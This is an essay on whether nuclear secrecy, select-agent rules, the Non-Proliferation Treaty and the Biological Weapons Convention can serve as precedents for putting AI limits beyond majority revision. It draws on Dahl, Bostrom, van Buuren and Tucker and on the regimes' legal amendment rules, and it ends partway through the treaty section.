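# Nuclear and biological hazard rules as precedents for putting AI limits beyond majority revision

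## What it means to put a rule beyond popular revision

In a democracy, a majority can normally repeal what an earlier majority enacted. Some rules on nuclear and biological hazards are a partial exception. The United States keeps a body of nuclear knowledge secret by statute. International inspectors track plutonium and highly enriched uranium in most countries, a treaty outlaws biological weapons, and two US federal departments decide which American laboratories may keep the most dangerous pathogens. Voters could in principle undo much of this, but the arrangements make it hard, and voters have seldom had occasion to try. People who want similar protection for limits on artificial intelligence (AI) cite these regimes as precedents. The comparison raises the question of whether a majority should be able to repeal a rule against a mistake that could kill millions of people.

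### Forms of insulation

Insulation is any arrangement that makes a rule hard for a current majority to change. The most visible kind is a special amendment procedure, such as a requirement that two-thirds of an apartment building's owners agree to any change in its bylaws. The US Constitution requires one supermajority to propose an amendment and another to ratify it.

Legislators can still vote to violate a treaty, but doing so breaks a promise to other countries. New York City, for example, cannot jail diplomats who ignore parking tickets, even if New Yorkers resent them, because the United States has promised other governments that their envoys are immune. Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state or local law, which moves a question from a smaller majority to a larger one. In 1973, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a night curfew on jet departures in Burbank, California,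 because federal law already governed aircraft noise.

Delegation gives the decision to an agency run by unelected officials, as when a central bank sets interest rates. Secrecy lets voters keep their vote but withholds the information they would need to use it. The US government does not publish its no-fly list, so a citizen who suspects the list is too long cannot check.

Only some of these arrangements are legally binding. Entrenchment, in the strict sense, means a legal bar or special procedure that an ordinary majority cannot overcome. American courts and scholars accept it in the Constitution but distrust it nearly everywhere else. Levinson and Sachs (2015) explain in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that, on the long-standing view, a legislature may not make a statute unrepealable or require a supermajority to repeal it. Constitutional entrenchment also has critics, and *Democratic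 Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* sets out their usual complaint that rigid constitutions are counter-majoritarian.

A rule is practically insulated when the majority has the legal power to change it but lacks the information, occasion or organization to do so. Levinson and Sachs count much of this as entrenchment too, which they call "functional entrenchment". They mainly argue that it often has the same effect as formal entrenchment while attracting almost none of the suspicion. Social Security, the US public pension, has no legal protection against repeal, but it created its own defenders, as Franklin Roosevelt intended.

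They also imagine a coalition that has just passed strict climate rules and expects to lose power. It could seek a constitutional amendment, try to pass an unrepealable statute, or change election laws in its own favor. It could also create tradable emissions permits, so that the firms holding them would lobby to keep the system, or give broad powers to a sympathetic agency. The legal scholar Richard Lazarus, whose work they discuss, suggested tying domestic climate law to a treaty so that abandoning it would be harder.

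Such devices can be combined. In the Basel Accords, the US Federal Reserve and other central banks agreed on the minimum capital that banks must hold. An American majority that wanted looser rules would first have to get past an agency with considerable independence from elected politicians, and then face the consequences of breaking an international agreement. Controls on nuclear material also combine a national regulator with a treaty.

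Levinson and Sachs call a rule entrenched only if it would survive a change in voters' preferences. Long life is not enough to show this. Laws against homicide, for example, last because people go on wanting them, so Levinson and Sachs don't call them entrenched. The precedents may not pass this test either. The ban on biological weapons may have lasted half a century because leaving a treaty harms the country that leaves, or because hardly any electorate has wanted the weapons. If the second explanation is right, the ban is a poor guide to how a limit on AI would fare among voters who wanted what it restricted.

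Levinson and Sachs find two standards in the literature for judging how hard a rule is to change. One compares the process for changing it with a more majoritarian one, such as a simple vote on a statute. The other compares it with how hard the rule was to make, and by that standard even the US Constitution may not count as entrenched, since it had to clear high hurdles to be adopted. US nuclear secrecy is not legally entrenched by either standard, because it rests on an ordinary statute, which Congress replaced in 1954 and could amend again. If a majority finds it hard to revise, the reason is mostly practical, since people cannot easily argue about the contents of files they are not allowed to read.

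That makes secrecy the most troubling kind of insulation for a democrat. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who says the conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Voters need publicity to hold officials to account, but they may also want policies that publicity would ruin. *Official Secrecy* is more critical. Democratic theory presumes citizens who know enough to steer the state, and on nuclear weapons the state deliberately keeps them from knowing. Voters can overcome other causes of ignorance, such as the difficulty of finding information, with enough effort. *Official Secrecy* treats concealment as uniquely damaging, even where it may be a necessary evil.

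Voters may also have no occasion to revise a rule, which is a less dramatic obstacle but probably a more common one. It is hard to imagine an American election being decided by which toxins belong on a federal list.

All of these devices protect mistaken rules as well as they protect good ones. Levinson and Sachs take from the critics a scenario in which a legislature bars itself from funding nuclear weapons for ten years, and then a threat appears that only nuclear weapons could deter. They also take seriously the opposite case, in which a short-sighted majority would throw away a sound policy.

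### Public legitimacy and justified authority

Whether people accept a rule insulated from popular revision is a separate question from whether they ought to. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. This section calls the sociological sense "public legitimacy" and the normative sense "justified authority". Public legitimacy is people's acceptance that a body has the right to make a rule, even when they dislike the rule. For example, a driver who thinks a speed limit is absurd but doesn't dispute the council's right to set it grants the council public legitimacy. A body has justified authority if it ought to have the power it holds, whatever anyone believes.

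The sociologist Max Weber based his account of legitimacy on belief alone. There are many rival tests for whether authority is justified, and one fits expert agencies especially well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is normally justified by helping people act on reasons they already have. A microbiologist, for example, already has good reason not to infect her neighbours. If she is more likely to avoid infecting them by following an agency's directives than by trusting her own judgment, then on Raz's view the agency has authority over her in this matter.

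So a regime can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. The agency might pass Raz's test even if every microbiologist in the country resents it and thinks it a usurper, or it might be popular but incompetent. Secrecy makes it easier for an incompetent agency to stay popular, since the public may trust it because its failures are classified. The political theorist David Beetham took a middle position, holding that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. A secret program that nobody objects to could fail that standard if people who learned what it did would find it wrong according to their own beliefs.

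Defenders of catastrophe rules often argue from necessity. They accept that citizens should know and decide, but hold that this principle gives way when enough lives are at stake. Such reasoning can lead to what Robert Dahl called guardianship, which is rule by a minority claimed to be better qualified than the public. The Blog of the APA (2026) published an objection to using the necessity argument to defend state secrecy. The objection is that once officials may override a principle above some threshold of danger, each unforeseen threat gives them a reason to reconsider the threshold, and they may keep lowering it until nothing remains of the principle. This is partly a prediction about how officials behave, so the record of nuclear and biological hazard rules can provide evidence for or against it.

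An outsider can look for signs of public legitimacy. Gilley (2006), in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, used nine indicators to score the legitimacy of 72 states. His longer list of possible signs includes surveys of trust, tax payment, election turnout, political violence and mass emigration. In his account, a citizen who supports the state "because it is doing well in creating jobs" is judging it from a public point of view, whereas one who supports it "because I have a job" is only reporting a benefit. Gilley measured whole states, so a single regime needs a somewhat different list.

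Compliance is the easiest sign to observe but among the weakest, because fear of prison also produces it. Consent is a stronger sign, as when a government joins a treaty it could have stayed out of, or a scientist accepts a restriction before any law imposes it. Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that American physicists accepted such a restriction in 1940. They withheld papers on nuclear fission and set up their own committee to review such work before publication, after a government committee had shown no interest in controls. Surveys can measure trust, but respondents may know little about the body they are rating.

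A person who sues an agency rejects something it did but accepts, by going to court, that a lawful procedure can settle the matter. A state that withdraws from a treaty, or a laboratory that destroys its samples to avoid the conditions for keeping them, leaves the rules behind altogether. Even so, it may still accept the body's right to make rules and simply find these ones too expensive. A majority repeals a rule when it has rejected the rule and has the means to remove it. The absence of repeal is much harder to interpret, because insulation exists to prevent repeal. The better insulated a rule is, the less we can infer from its survival about what people think of it.

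### The four regimes, and limits on AI

The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, put US nuclear secrecy into statute. It created a category called Restricted Data for information on making and using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power. As Quist explains, information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it originates, which specialists call "born classified". An official decision is needed only to release it. The category includes ideas that private people produce without government money or contact. A five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission first administered the system, and the Department of Energy does so today.

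Controls on weapons-usable material apply to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials a nuclear explosive requires. National regulators license and guard them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, adds safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The five members it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the treaty.

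Select agents are pathogens and toxins on US federal lists, among them Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Only registered laboratories and cleared people may hold them. Congress passed a law on transfers between laboratories in 1996 and extended control to possession and use in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the select agent program. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, counted 276 laboratories working with select agents.

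The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Convention has no inspectorate and no standing procedure for members to check one another's compliance, and they are still negotiating over this. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group that met in August 2026 had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations on verification and other topics for a review conference in 2027.

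AI limits are rules that forbid or restrict developing, releasing or using AI systems because of catastrophic risk. Supporters of putting these rules beyond majority revision include the advocacy groups ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want a treaty against building superintelligent AI. They also include the leaders of OpenAI, who suggested in 2023 that such systems would eventually need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

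## Arguments about who should decide on catastrophic risks

Voters are free to make bad decisions about taxes and schools, so anyone who wants to put a rule against catastrophe beyond majority revision has to explain why this subject is different. The usual explanation is that some errors are irreversible, that the knowledge needed to avoid them is technical and partly secret, and that majorities pay too little attention to disasters that have not happened yet.

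### The case for insulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the premise about irreversible errors its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

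Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

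If he is right about even one technology, that weakens the usual defense of majority rule, which is that voters can correct their mistakes. Voters can change a bad tax rate once they see its results, but they may not get the chance to vote again after permitting the wrong experiment.

Bostrom also shows how secrecy could become unavoidable. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but he could hardly have persuaded them without telling them the secret. Similarly, a government that decided to ban nuclear physics would have had to close university departments without telling the public why, because an explanation could have revealed the secret.

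Bostrom expects the public to accept drastic measures after bombs have destroyed a few cities. Without such warnings, he writes, "the will to robust preventive action may never materialize". He points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat yet agreed on only limited disarmament after decades of effort. But this is evidence about how governments act, and polls in many countries have found more public support for banning nuclear weapons than governments have shown.

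In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. Voters might neglect a danger they have never experienced even more than they neglect floods, or they might overreact to it if it frightens them.

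Finally, Bostrom argues that international agreements and the systems for enforcing them take years to set up, whereas a dangerous method could spread online in hours or days. Protections would therefore have to exist before most people saw any need for them.

Bostrom's argument does not by itself justify insulating rules from majorities. The people he most wants to stop are rare individuals, perhaps one in a million. He wants a state able to suppress acts that a "very large supermajority" strongly condemns, and such a supermajority has no wish to repeal the rule against them. The case for insulation also requires the premise that the majority might someday want what the rule forbids, or might let the rule lapse through neglect.

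Bostrom's argument about other countries comes closer. He says that a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, could endanger everyone else if a single attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions. The obstacle might then be a national majority with respectable reasons. He also says that his hypothesis would be satisfied if one dominant superpower imposed a solution on the rest of the world, legitimately or not.

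Bostrom concedes that surveillance and world government could go badly wrong. A despot could use the surveillance, and an ideology or interest group that captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. The premise about irreversible errors supports both sides, because creating a government that nobody can remove would also be an irreversible error. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

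### Dahl's case against guardianship

Robert Dahl began writing about this problem soon after the first hydrogen bomb tests. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) reprints parts of his 1953 essay "Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process". Dahl thought it a plain fact that democratic processes were not working for atomic energy policy. In his view, secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than the decisions of any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler. But he didn't think openness would be enough, because "secrecy or no" these choices seemed too difficult for wide popular control. He wrote that traditional democratic theory offered "no rational answer", though he allowed that a healthy democracy might just need time to adjust.

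Dahl gave his own answer in 1985 in a short book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. That March he presented part of it as a lecture at the Catholic University in Santiago, while Chile was still under military dictatorship. In the published lecture, *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) accepts that probably no set of policies supports the case for guardianship better than those on nuclear weapons, since few subjects are as complex and none could affect more people. He then asks what the guardians would need to know.

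Many decisions about nuclear weapons are moral ones, such as whether nuclear war is ever justifiable, how much risk of it a country may run for the sake of deterrence, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl gives the example of whether the United States should destroy Soviet cities if Soviet missiles had already destroyed American ones. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops answered that it should not. Other people disagree, but a missile engineer has no special qualification to settle the matter. Dahl suspects that specialized work on such weapons may even dull a person's moral sense.

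A defender of guardianship could reply that we should train better guardians who know both ethics and engineering. Dahl answers that no discipline combines the two, and that becoming an expert in one subject means remaining ignorant of others. He also argues that technical judgments often depend on untested assumptions about how the world works. In one of his examples, American planners decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics using only common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time of the lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads.

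Uncertainty further weakens experts' claim to decide. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Most people choose the certain program when the options are described this way, but choose the gamble when the same options are worded differently. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

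He then offers a choice between two nuclear strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if war comes, virtually all Americans die. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. If the chance of war is 10 percent under the first strategy and 40 percent under the second, expected deaths are equal, at a tenth of the population. The choice then depends on how one feels about a small risk of losing everyone, a question that has no expert answer.

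In this example, somebody still has to estimate the 10 and 40 percent figures, and Dahl has not shown that ordinary voters would do it as well as specialists. He grants that some judgments require specialized knowledge, but concludes that experts should work under democratic government rather than replace it.

Dahl says guardians would also need virtue, meaning the will to pursue the common good over their own. If officials abuse delegated authority, the public can take it back. Under guardianship the authority is alienated, meaning the public has given it away for good and its only remedy is revolution. Dahl thinks the record of authoritarian regimes that claimed to guard the common good should discourage anyone from trying guardianship. Subordinates told the rulers what they wanted to hear, and nobody found a satisfactory way to select guardians or remove bad ones.

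Few insulated rules in a democracy alienate authority outright. Congress can still amend the Atomic Energy Act, so the authority it confers is formally delegated. But Dahl thought delegation could become alienation without any change in the law. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes a passage from his book in which he supposes that citizens know too little to "understand the terms on which we can safely delegate authority". In that case, he writes, they have in practice lost control, and democratic forms conceal a regime of guardianship.

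Dahl's final argument conflicts with Bostrom's. He says that a chance to make mistakes is also a chance to learn, and that people who never govern themselves do not develop the moral capacity to do so. Bostrom could reply that a country cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it. Dahl's partial answer is that undemocratic leaders made the worst blunders of the twentieth century, so taking decisions away from the public does not remove the danger. The weight his argument deserves depends on whether the decision can be reversed. A missile launch is irreversible, but the government can usually put a toxin back on a federal list after dropping it, although it may never recover a sample that someone steals in the meantime.

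### Panels of ordinary citizens

Dahl wanted judgments that were both informed and democratic, and thought a panel chosen by lot could supply them. Spada and Peixoto trace the idea to his book *After the Revolution?* (1970). In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he called such a panel a "minipopulus" and described perhaps a thousand randomly selected citizens deliberating on a single issue for perhaps a year. They could hold hearings and consult specialists, and their conclusions would inform the legislature without replacing it. Unlike a poll of people who have hardly considered a question, the panel would show what they might think after studying it.

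Foreign Policy In Focus dismisses the proposals for citizen participation in Dahl's 1985 book as "tweaking", arguing that the real remedy is to abolish nuclear weapons. That may be so, but it leaves open who should decide on abolition. A citizen panel seems well suited to the moral questions in Dahl's lecture. A thousand people with a year to spend could form a serious view on how much risk of war to accept for the sake of deterrence.

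A panel deciding on such risks would soon run into secrecy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, wrote about the arms race in "Atomic Weapons and American Policy," published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1953. He thought it important that everyone know certain facts about what lay ahead, but added, "I cannot write of them." He reported that every responsible group with whom he had discussed them candidly had come away anxious and somber. If he was right, a panel without access to secrets would have underestimated the danger.

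The government could give the panelists security clearances, but it would probably reject some of them for their debts, criminal records or relatives abroad, and the panel would no longer be a random sample. Those who passed could not explain their reasons to anyone else, so the public would still have to trust the decision-makers, who would now be a thousand strangers instead of five commissioners. That is probably an improvement, since the strangers have no agency to defend.

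Secrecy can interfere with the panel's work even when the panel needs no secret facts. The panelists might conclude that their country should keep nuclear weapons as a threat but never fire them. Publishing that conclusion would weaken the threat.

A panel that deliberates for a year could decide in advance whether the country should ever strike first, but not whether to answer an incoming missile. The delay matters less for most prohibitions, because the restriction can stay in force while the panel works. After a sudden discovery of the kind Bostrom fears, however, an agency would have to impose an emergency restriction by itself, and a panel could review it afterwards.

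### Conflicts that are inherent and conflicts that depend on strategy

Dahl treated nuclear weapons as one difficult subject. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), the researcher Sterre van Buuren distinguishes between conflicts with democracy that arise from the weapons themselves and those that arise from beliefs about strategy. She counts a decision as democratic if citizens can control it in at least one of three ways, all of which require information: choosing and removing representatives, organizing groups to pressure the government, or taking part directly.

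The most obvious conflict with democracy is that one person can order a launch. Van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* recounts Richard Nixon's 1974 boast that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later millions of people would be dead. Governments usually defend this arrangement by the need for speed, but van Buuren replies that only retaliation has to be fast. In 1985 the United States estimated that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is enough time to consult some legislators.

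Even retaliation need not be immediate. Missile submarines can survive an attack and fire weeks later, and India plans for a delayed response that would give it time to re-establish its leadership. Sole launch authority therefore depends on a strategic choice to retaliate quickly, though van Buuren admits that governments have strong incentives to make that choice. Governments that fear a first strike would kill every elected leader may have to leave the decision to military officers if they plan to wait. British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister for this situation, which voters are not allowed to read and so cannot judge.

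She reaches a similar conclusion about deception. A government that believes deterrence requires a convincing threat cannot admit that it might be bluffing. Candidates for office cannot admit it either, so voters cannot tell who would really use the weapons. If an arsenal deters attack merely by existing, leaders have no need to bluff and could publish much more about costs, risks and past decisions. Van Buuren reports that the US government takes an average of 57 years to declassify a nuclear document, by which time most of the officials responsible will have died.

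Nuclear weapons would conflict with democracy in other ways under any strategy. In a conventional war, citizens can refuse to enlist or to work in the factories. A nuclear war could end before they could withdraw their consent, and it could destroy the courts and elections through which they would punish the people who started it. It would also affect people around the world who had no vote in any nuclear-armed state. For these reasons van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are always incompatible with democracy, although governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic than it is.

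The argument about people abroad applies well beyond nuclear weapons. It also implies that no national electorate could legitimately decide alone on research into a pathogen that might cross borders. Those who accept this have a reason to put some rules in treaties, which one country's majority cannot revise alone. Their reason is that a national majority is too small to decide, whereas Bostrom's is that majorities are short-sighted.

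### Insulating a power and insulating a prohibition

Under the present arrangement, a US president needs almost nobody's consent to use nuclear weapons. Van Buuren draws on the literary scholar Elaine Scarry, who called this a "thermonuclear monarchy" in a 2014 book. Scarry argues that it violates the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. She also reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading military force through the population so that leaders cannot fight without the consent of many people.

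In *Liberal Democracy and Nuclear Despotism* (2013), Thomas Doyle argues that a liberal democracy that relies on nuclear weapons to protect its constitution ends up violating important parts of that constitution and breaking its commitments to international law. Kennette Benedict, a former director of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues more broadly that since the Second World War, people in the United States have stopped regarding citizen participation in national security policy as legitimate.

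Scarry and Doyle mainly object to the ability of a few officials to kill millions of people. The rules on select agents and biological weapons restrict or prohibit activities and give no one that power, so an argument against insulating it need not apply to them. One could accept Scarry's whole argument and still want to entrench a ban on nuclear weapons. The harm from a mistake also differs. A president who wrongly orders a launch does irreversible harm within an hour, whereas an official who wrongly forbids an experiment usually leaves things as they were, and a later official can permit it.

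People need powers to enforce prohibitions. Bostrom illustrates this with an extreme case, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers watch the footage it selects. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. Even if it existed only to enforce a ban on mass murder, which nearly everyone supports, its operators would be able to watch everyone.

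A prohibition with exemptions also gives power to whoever is exempt. The Atomic Energy Commission kept nuclear information from the public while producing nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids those weapons to all but five of its members. A law that stopped everyone from building a certain kind of AI system would be a fairly pure prohibition. If it let one licensed company continue, it would also give that company a monopoly, and Scarry's objection might apply again.

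A secrecy law restricts debate about itself, unlike a law against keeping anthrax at home, which leaves people free to argue about anthrax. Any prohibition can also do harm by preventing something valuable, such as a vaccine. Officials can lift the prohibition later, but that won't help people who died in the meantime.

### Delegation with review

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes a position between guardianship and direct popular control. His main reason for insulating an agency from politicians is that it helps a government keep its commitments. A government may sincerely want low inflation and still be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so it gives the decision to a central bank. Tucker does not think expertise alone justifies an independent agency, since politicians can take expert advice and still make the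 decision themselves.

Tucker sets conditions for delegating decisions to an agency. The legislature must be able to state a clear goal and monitor progress toward it. Society's preferences about the goal should be fairly stable, and legislators should have good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency should not make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Legislators should define its powers and limits, require it to explain its decisions in public, and decide in advance what happens in an emergency. They also keep the ability to change its mandate.

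Delegating authority that the public can take back answers Dahl's main objection. It also fits one argument for insulation, that it addresses a commitment problem much like the one inflation poses. People may want strict laboratory controls in general but find a reason to relax them every year in which nothing goes wrong.

Catastrophes fit the central bank model less well in another respect, which is that success is harder to measure. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see when a central bank misses its target. An agency that guards against an event that has never happened has no such figure, and people may be unable to tell for years whether it is competent or lucky. Van Buuren describes the same difficulty with nuclear deterrence, whose supporters have to prove its success largely from wars that did not occur.

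Dahl's argument about values is also a problem for delegating these decisions to agencies. If Congress tells an agency to protect the public from dangerous pathogens without specifying how much useful research the country should give up for a small reduction in risk, the agency has to decide that whenever it writes a rule. On Tucker's principles, legislators should make these choices themselves, but they may have little incentive to do so when few voters are paying attention.

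Consent can also become outdated. Van Buuren, following the political theorist Leah Downey, argues that delegation stays democratic only while it responds to what the public wants. By that standard, a 1954 vote in Congress does little to justify a secrecy system today unless later legislators have seriously reconsidered it. Secrecy makes the standard harder to meet, because a congressional committee with clearances can review an agency's classified work but cannot tell voters everything it finds.

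People who fear majorities have the opposite worry, that an agency offers only a delay if a majority can abolish it. A delay helps a good deal against a passing enthusiasm, but it will not stop a majority that keeps wanting the same thing for ten years. Tucker would presumably say that such a majority ought to win. Someone who accepts Bostrom's premise about irreversible errors might disagree and want entrenchment or a treaty as well as an agency.

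### Claims that evidence could test

Historical evidence cannot settle how much extra risk self-government is worth, but it can help test the factual claims on which the positions also depend, such as how often errors are irreversible. Researchers could look for cases where officials set a rule too loosely or too strictly, then check whether anyone corrected it and what harm occurred first. If timely corrections are common, Dahl's argument about learning applies to most decisions, and the case for insulation is limited to a few exceptional ones.

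The claim that majorities neglect rare disasters implies that legislatures and voters will weaken protections, or fail to fund them, in years without a shock. Evidence that voters regularly asked for stricter rules than officials wanted would count against the claim. If strict rules were passed only after a shock, that would support Bostrom's worry about warnings, but it would also show that majorities can act.

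Those who want to put these rules beyond majority revision must also show that insiders judge the risks better than outsiders do. Accident reports and failed predictions are evidence on this question, especially where officials rejected a warning from outside critics. The comparison has to separate technical judgments from moral ones, since Dahl disputes the experts' authority mainly on moral questions.

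Declassified files can help show whether the guardians were virtuous. If officials used secrecy for its stated purpose, the files should contain mostly technical details that would have helped an enemy. If Dahl's suspicions are right, they should also contain facts that would have embarrassed the officials. Van Buuren cites historical research which found that American officials had denied accidents and greatly understated the cost of the arsenal, so Dahl's suspicions have some basis. To support Tucker's position, we would also need cases in which a legislature, court or auditor found a fault in an insulated body and made it change.

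## What the legal texts allow voters and legislatures to change

The case for treating nuclear and biological rules as precedents for entrenched AI limits is partly legal, and readers can check that part against the rules' clauses on revision. The relevant texts are US statutes, two treaties, and a UN resolution that binds even countries outside both treaties.

### Nuclear secrecy

Congress can amend the Atomic Energy Act like any other federal law. A majority of each house has to pass the change, and then either the president has to sign it or two-thirds of each house has to override a veto. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members usually have to agree to end debate before a vote.

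Even so, the rules on Restricted Data are harder to change than those on other government secrets. According to the Department of Energy's *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports*, ordinary national security information falls under an executive order and Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. A new president can replace the executive order alone but needs Congress to abolish the Restricted Data category. Quist knew of no other US statute that had set up a program to restrict information.

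Executive officials decide which Restricted Data to release. The U.S. Code still assigns this job to the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Department of Energy now does it. The department has to review the data continuously and declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons, the Department of Defense has to agree, and the president decides when the two departments disagree. The procedure includes no public hearing, comment period or deadline.

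The two departments can also move weapons data into a second category, which Quist calls Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information stays secret because officials still protect it as defense information. They can later return weapon designs to the stricter category if they think it suits the designs better.

Congress wrote a principle of openness into the Act, under which officials should permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, partly to support criticism and "public understanding". But the principle only guides officials' judgment, and a citizen probably could not use it to force the release of a document.

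A majority that wanted less secrecy could elect a president whose appointees would release more information, or a Congress that would narrow the definition of Restricted Data. The law makes neither especially difficult, although voters would have to debate the secrecy of files they cannot read. A later majority cannot make a document secret again once the government has published it.

### Select agents

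Congress left the choice of pathogens on the select agent list to the health secretary. *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the main section of the U.S. Code on the program, requires the secretary to set the list by regulation and review it at least every two years. The secretary must consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. Under the general U.S. law on agency rules, the health department normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments.

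The Department of Agriculture keeps a parallel list for threats to animals and plants. The U.S. Code requires the agriculture secretary to consider whether the harm from listing an agent would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving it off. Paul Tucker wants legislators to make this kind of value judgment themselves. For human diseases, Congress left that judgment to the health secretary, who may consider any other criteria that seem appropriate.

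A change to the list can take years even when hardly anyone objects. In March 2020 the health department asked for comments on removing three species of Brucella, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. According to its final rule in the Federal Register (2024), 325 of the 335 comments supported removing at least one of them, and only two commenters wanted to keep them. A committee of federal experts held seven meetings on the comments, the last in December 2020. The department published its formal proposal in January 2024, and the removal took effect in January 2025. No legal step explains the three years between the last meeting and the proposal. The COVID-19 pandemic probably caused some of the delay, which few voters would have noticed.

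Most comments came from researchers, laboratories, state veterinarians and livestock associations. They argued that the controls were holding back better tests and vaccines, and that the delay was hurting ranchers. So anyone can comment, but mainly people with a professional interest do, and a list of bacteria may be unlikely to attract many others.

The department can also overrule commenters. It put Nipah virus in Tier 1, the group of select agents under the strictest rules, although nine of ten commenters opposed this. It had also proposed taking the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1. Nine commenters agreed, but the department kept the bacteria in Tier 1 after three others objected that separate rules for the bacteria and the toxin would cause confusion. These decisions may well have been right, since the law requires officials to weigh evidence and they have no duty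 to count opinions. Another commenter wanted to replace the list with a system based on risk. The department replied that the statute requires a list, so only Congress could make that change.

Officials can add an agent much faster. CDC (2021), the health department's disease control agency, listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of two SARS coronaviruses in an interim rule that took effect on the day of publication, and took comments afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Interim Final Rule SARS CoV SARS CoV 2 Chimeric Viruses* (2022) defends this route as essential to protect the public from a release, and notes that officials had used it before, including for the 1918 influenza virus. During a public health emergency, the secretary can also loosen the rules quickly but temporarily, by exempting a person for 30 days, with one extension allowed.

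The list is public, but the law bars the federal agencies involved from disclosing, under the freedom of information law, documents that show which laboratory holds which agent. The ban also covers reports of thefts, losses and releases. It does not allow officials to withhold information from congressional committees, and agencies may still disclose summary statistics. Voters can therefore debate whether anthrax belongs on the list more easily than whether a local laboratory is safe.

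Some federal officials have thought this too secretive. The National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015), which drew on comments from 118 people and organizations, recommended regularly informing the public about research on select agents, including laboratory incidents. It also identified a need to reconcile federal disclosure policy with state and local laws.

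### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, is very hard to amend. Under Article VIII, any member may propose an amendment, and a third of the members can require a conference on it. Approval requires a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal was circulated. The Board has 35 seats, so more than thirty governments may each hold a veto.

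The same governments must also ratify the amendment before it can enter into force, and it then binds only the countries that have ratified it. In the United States, ratification would normally require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

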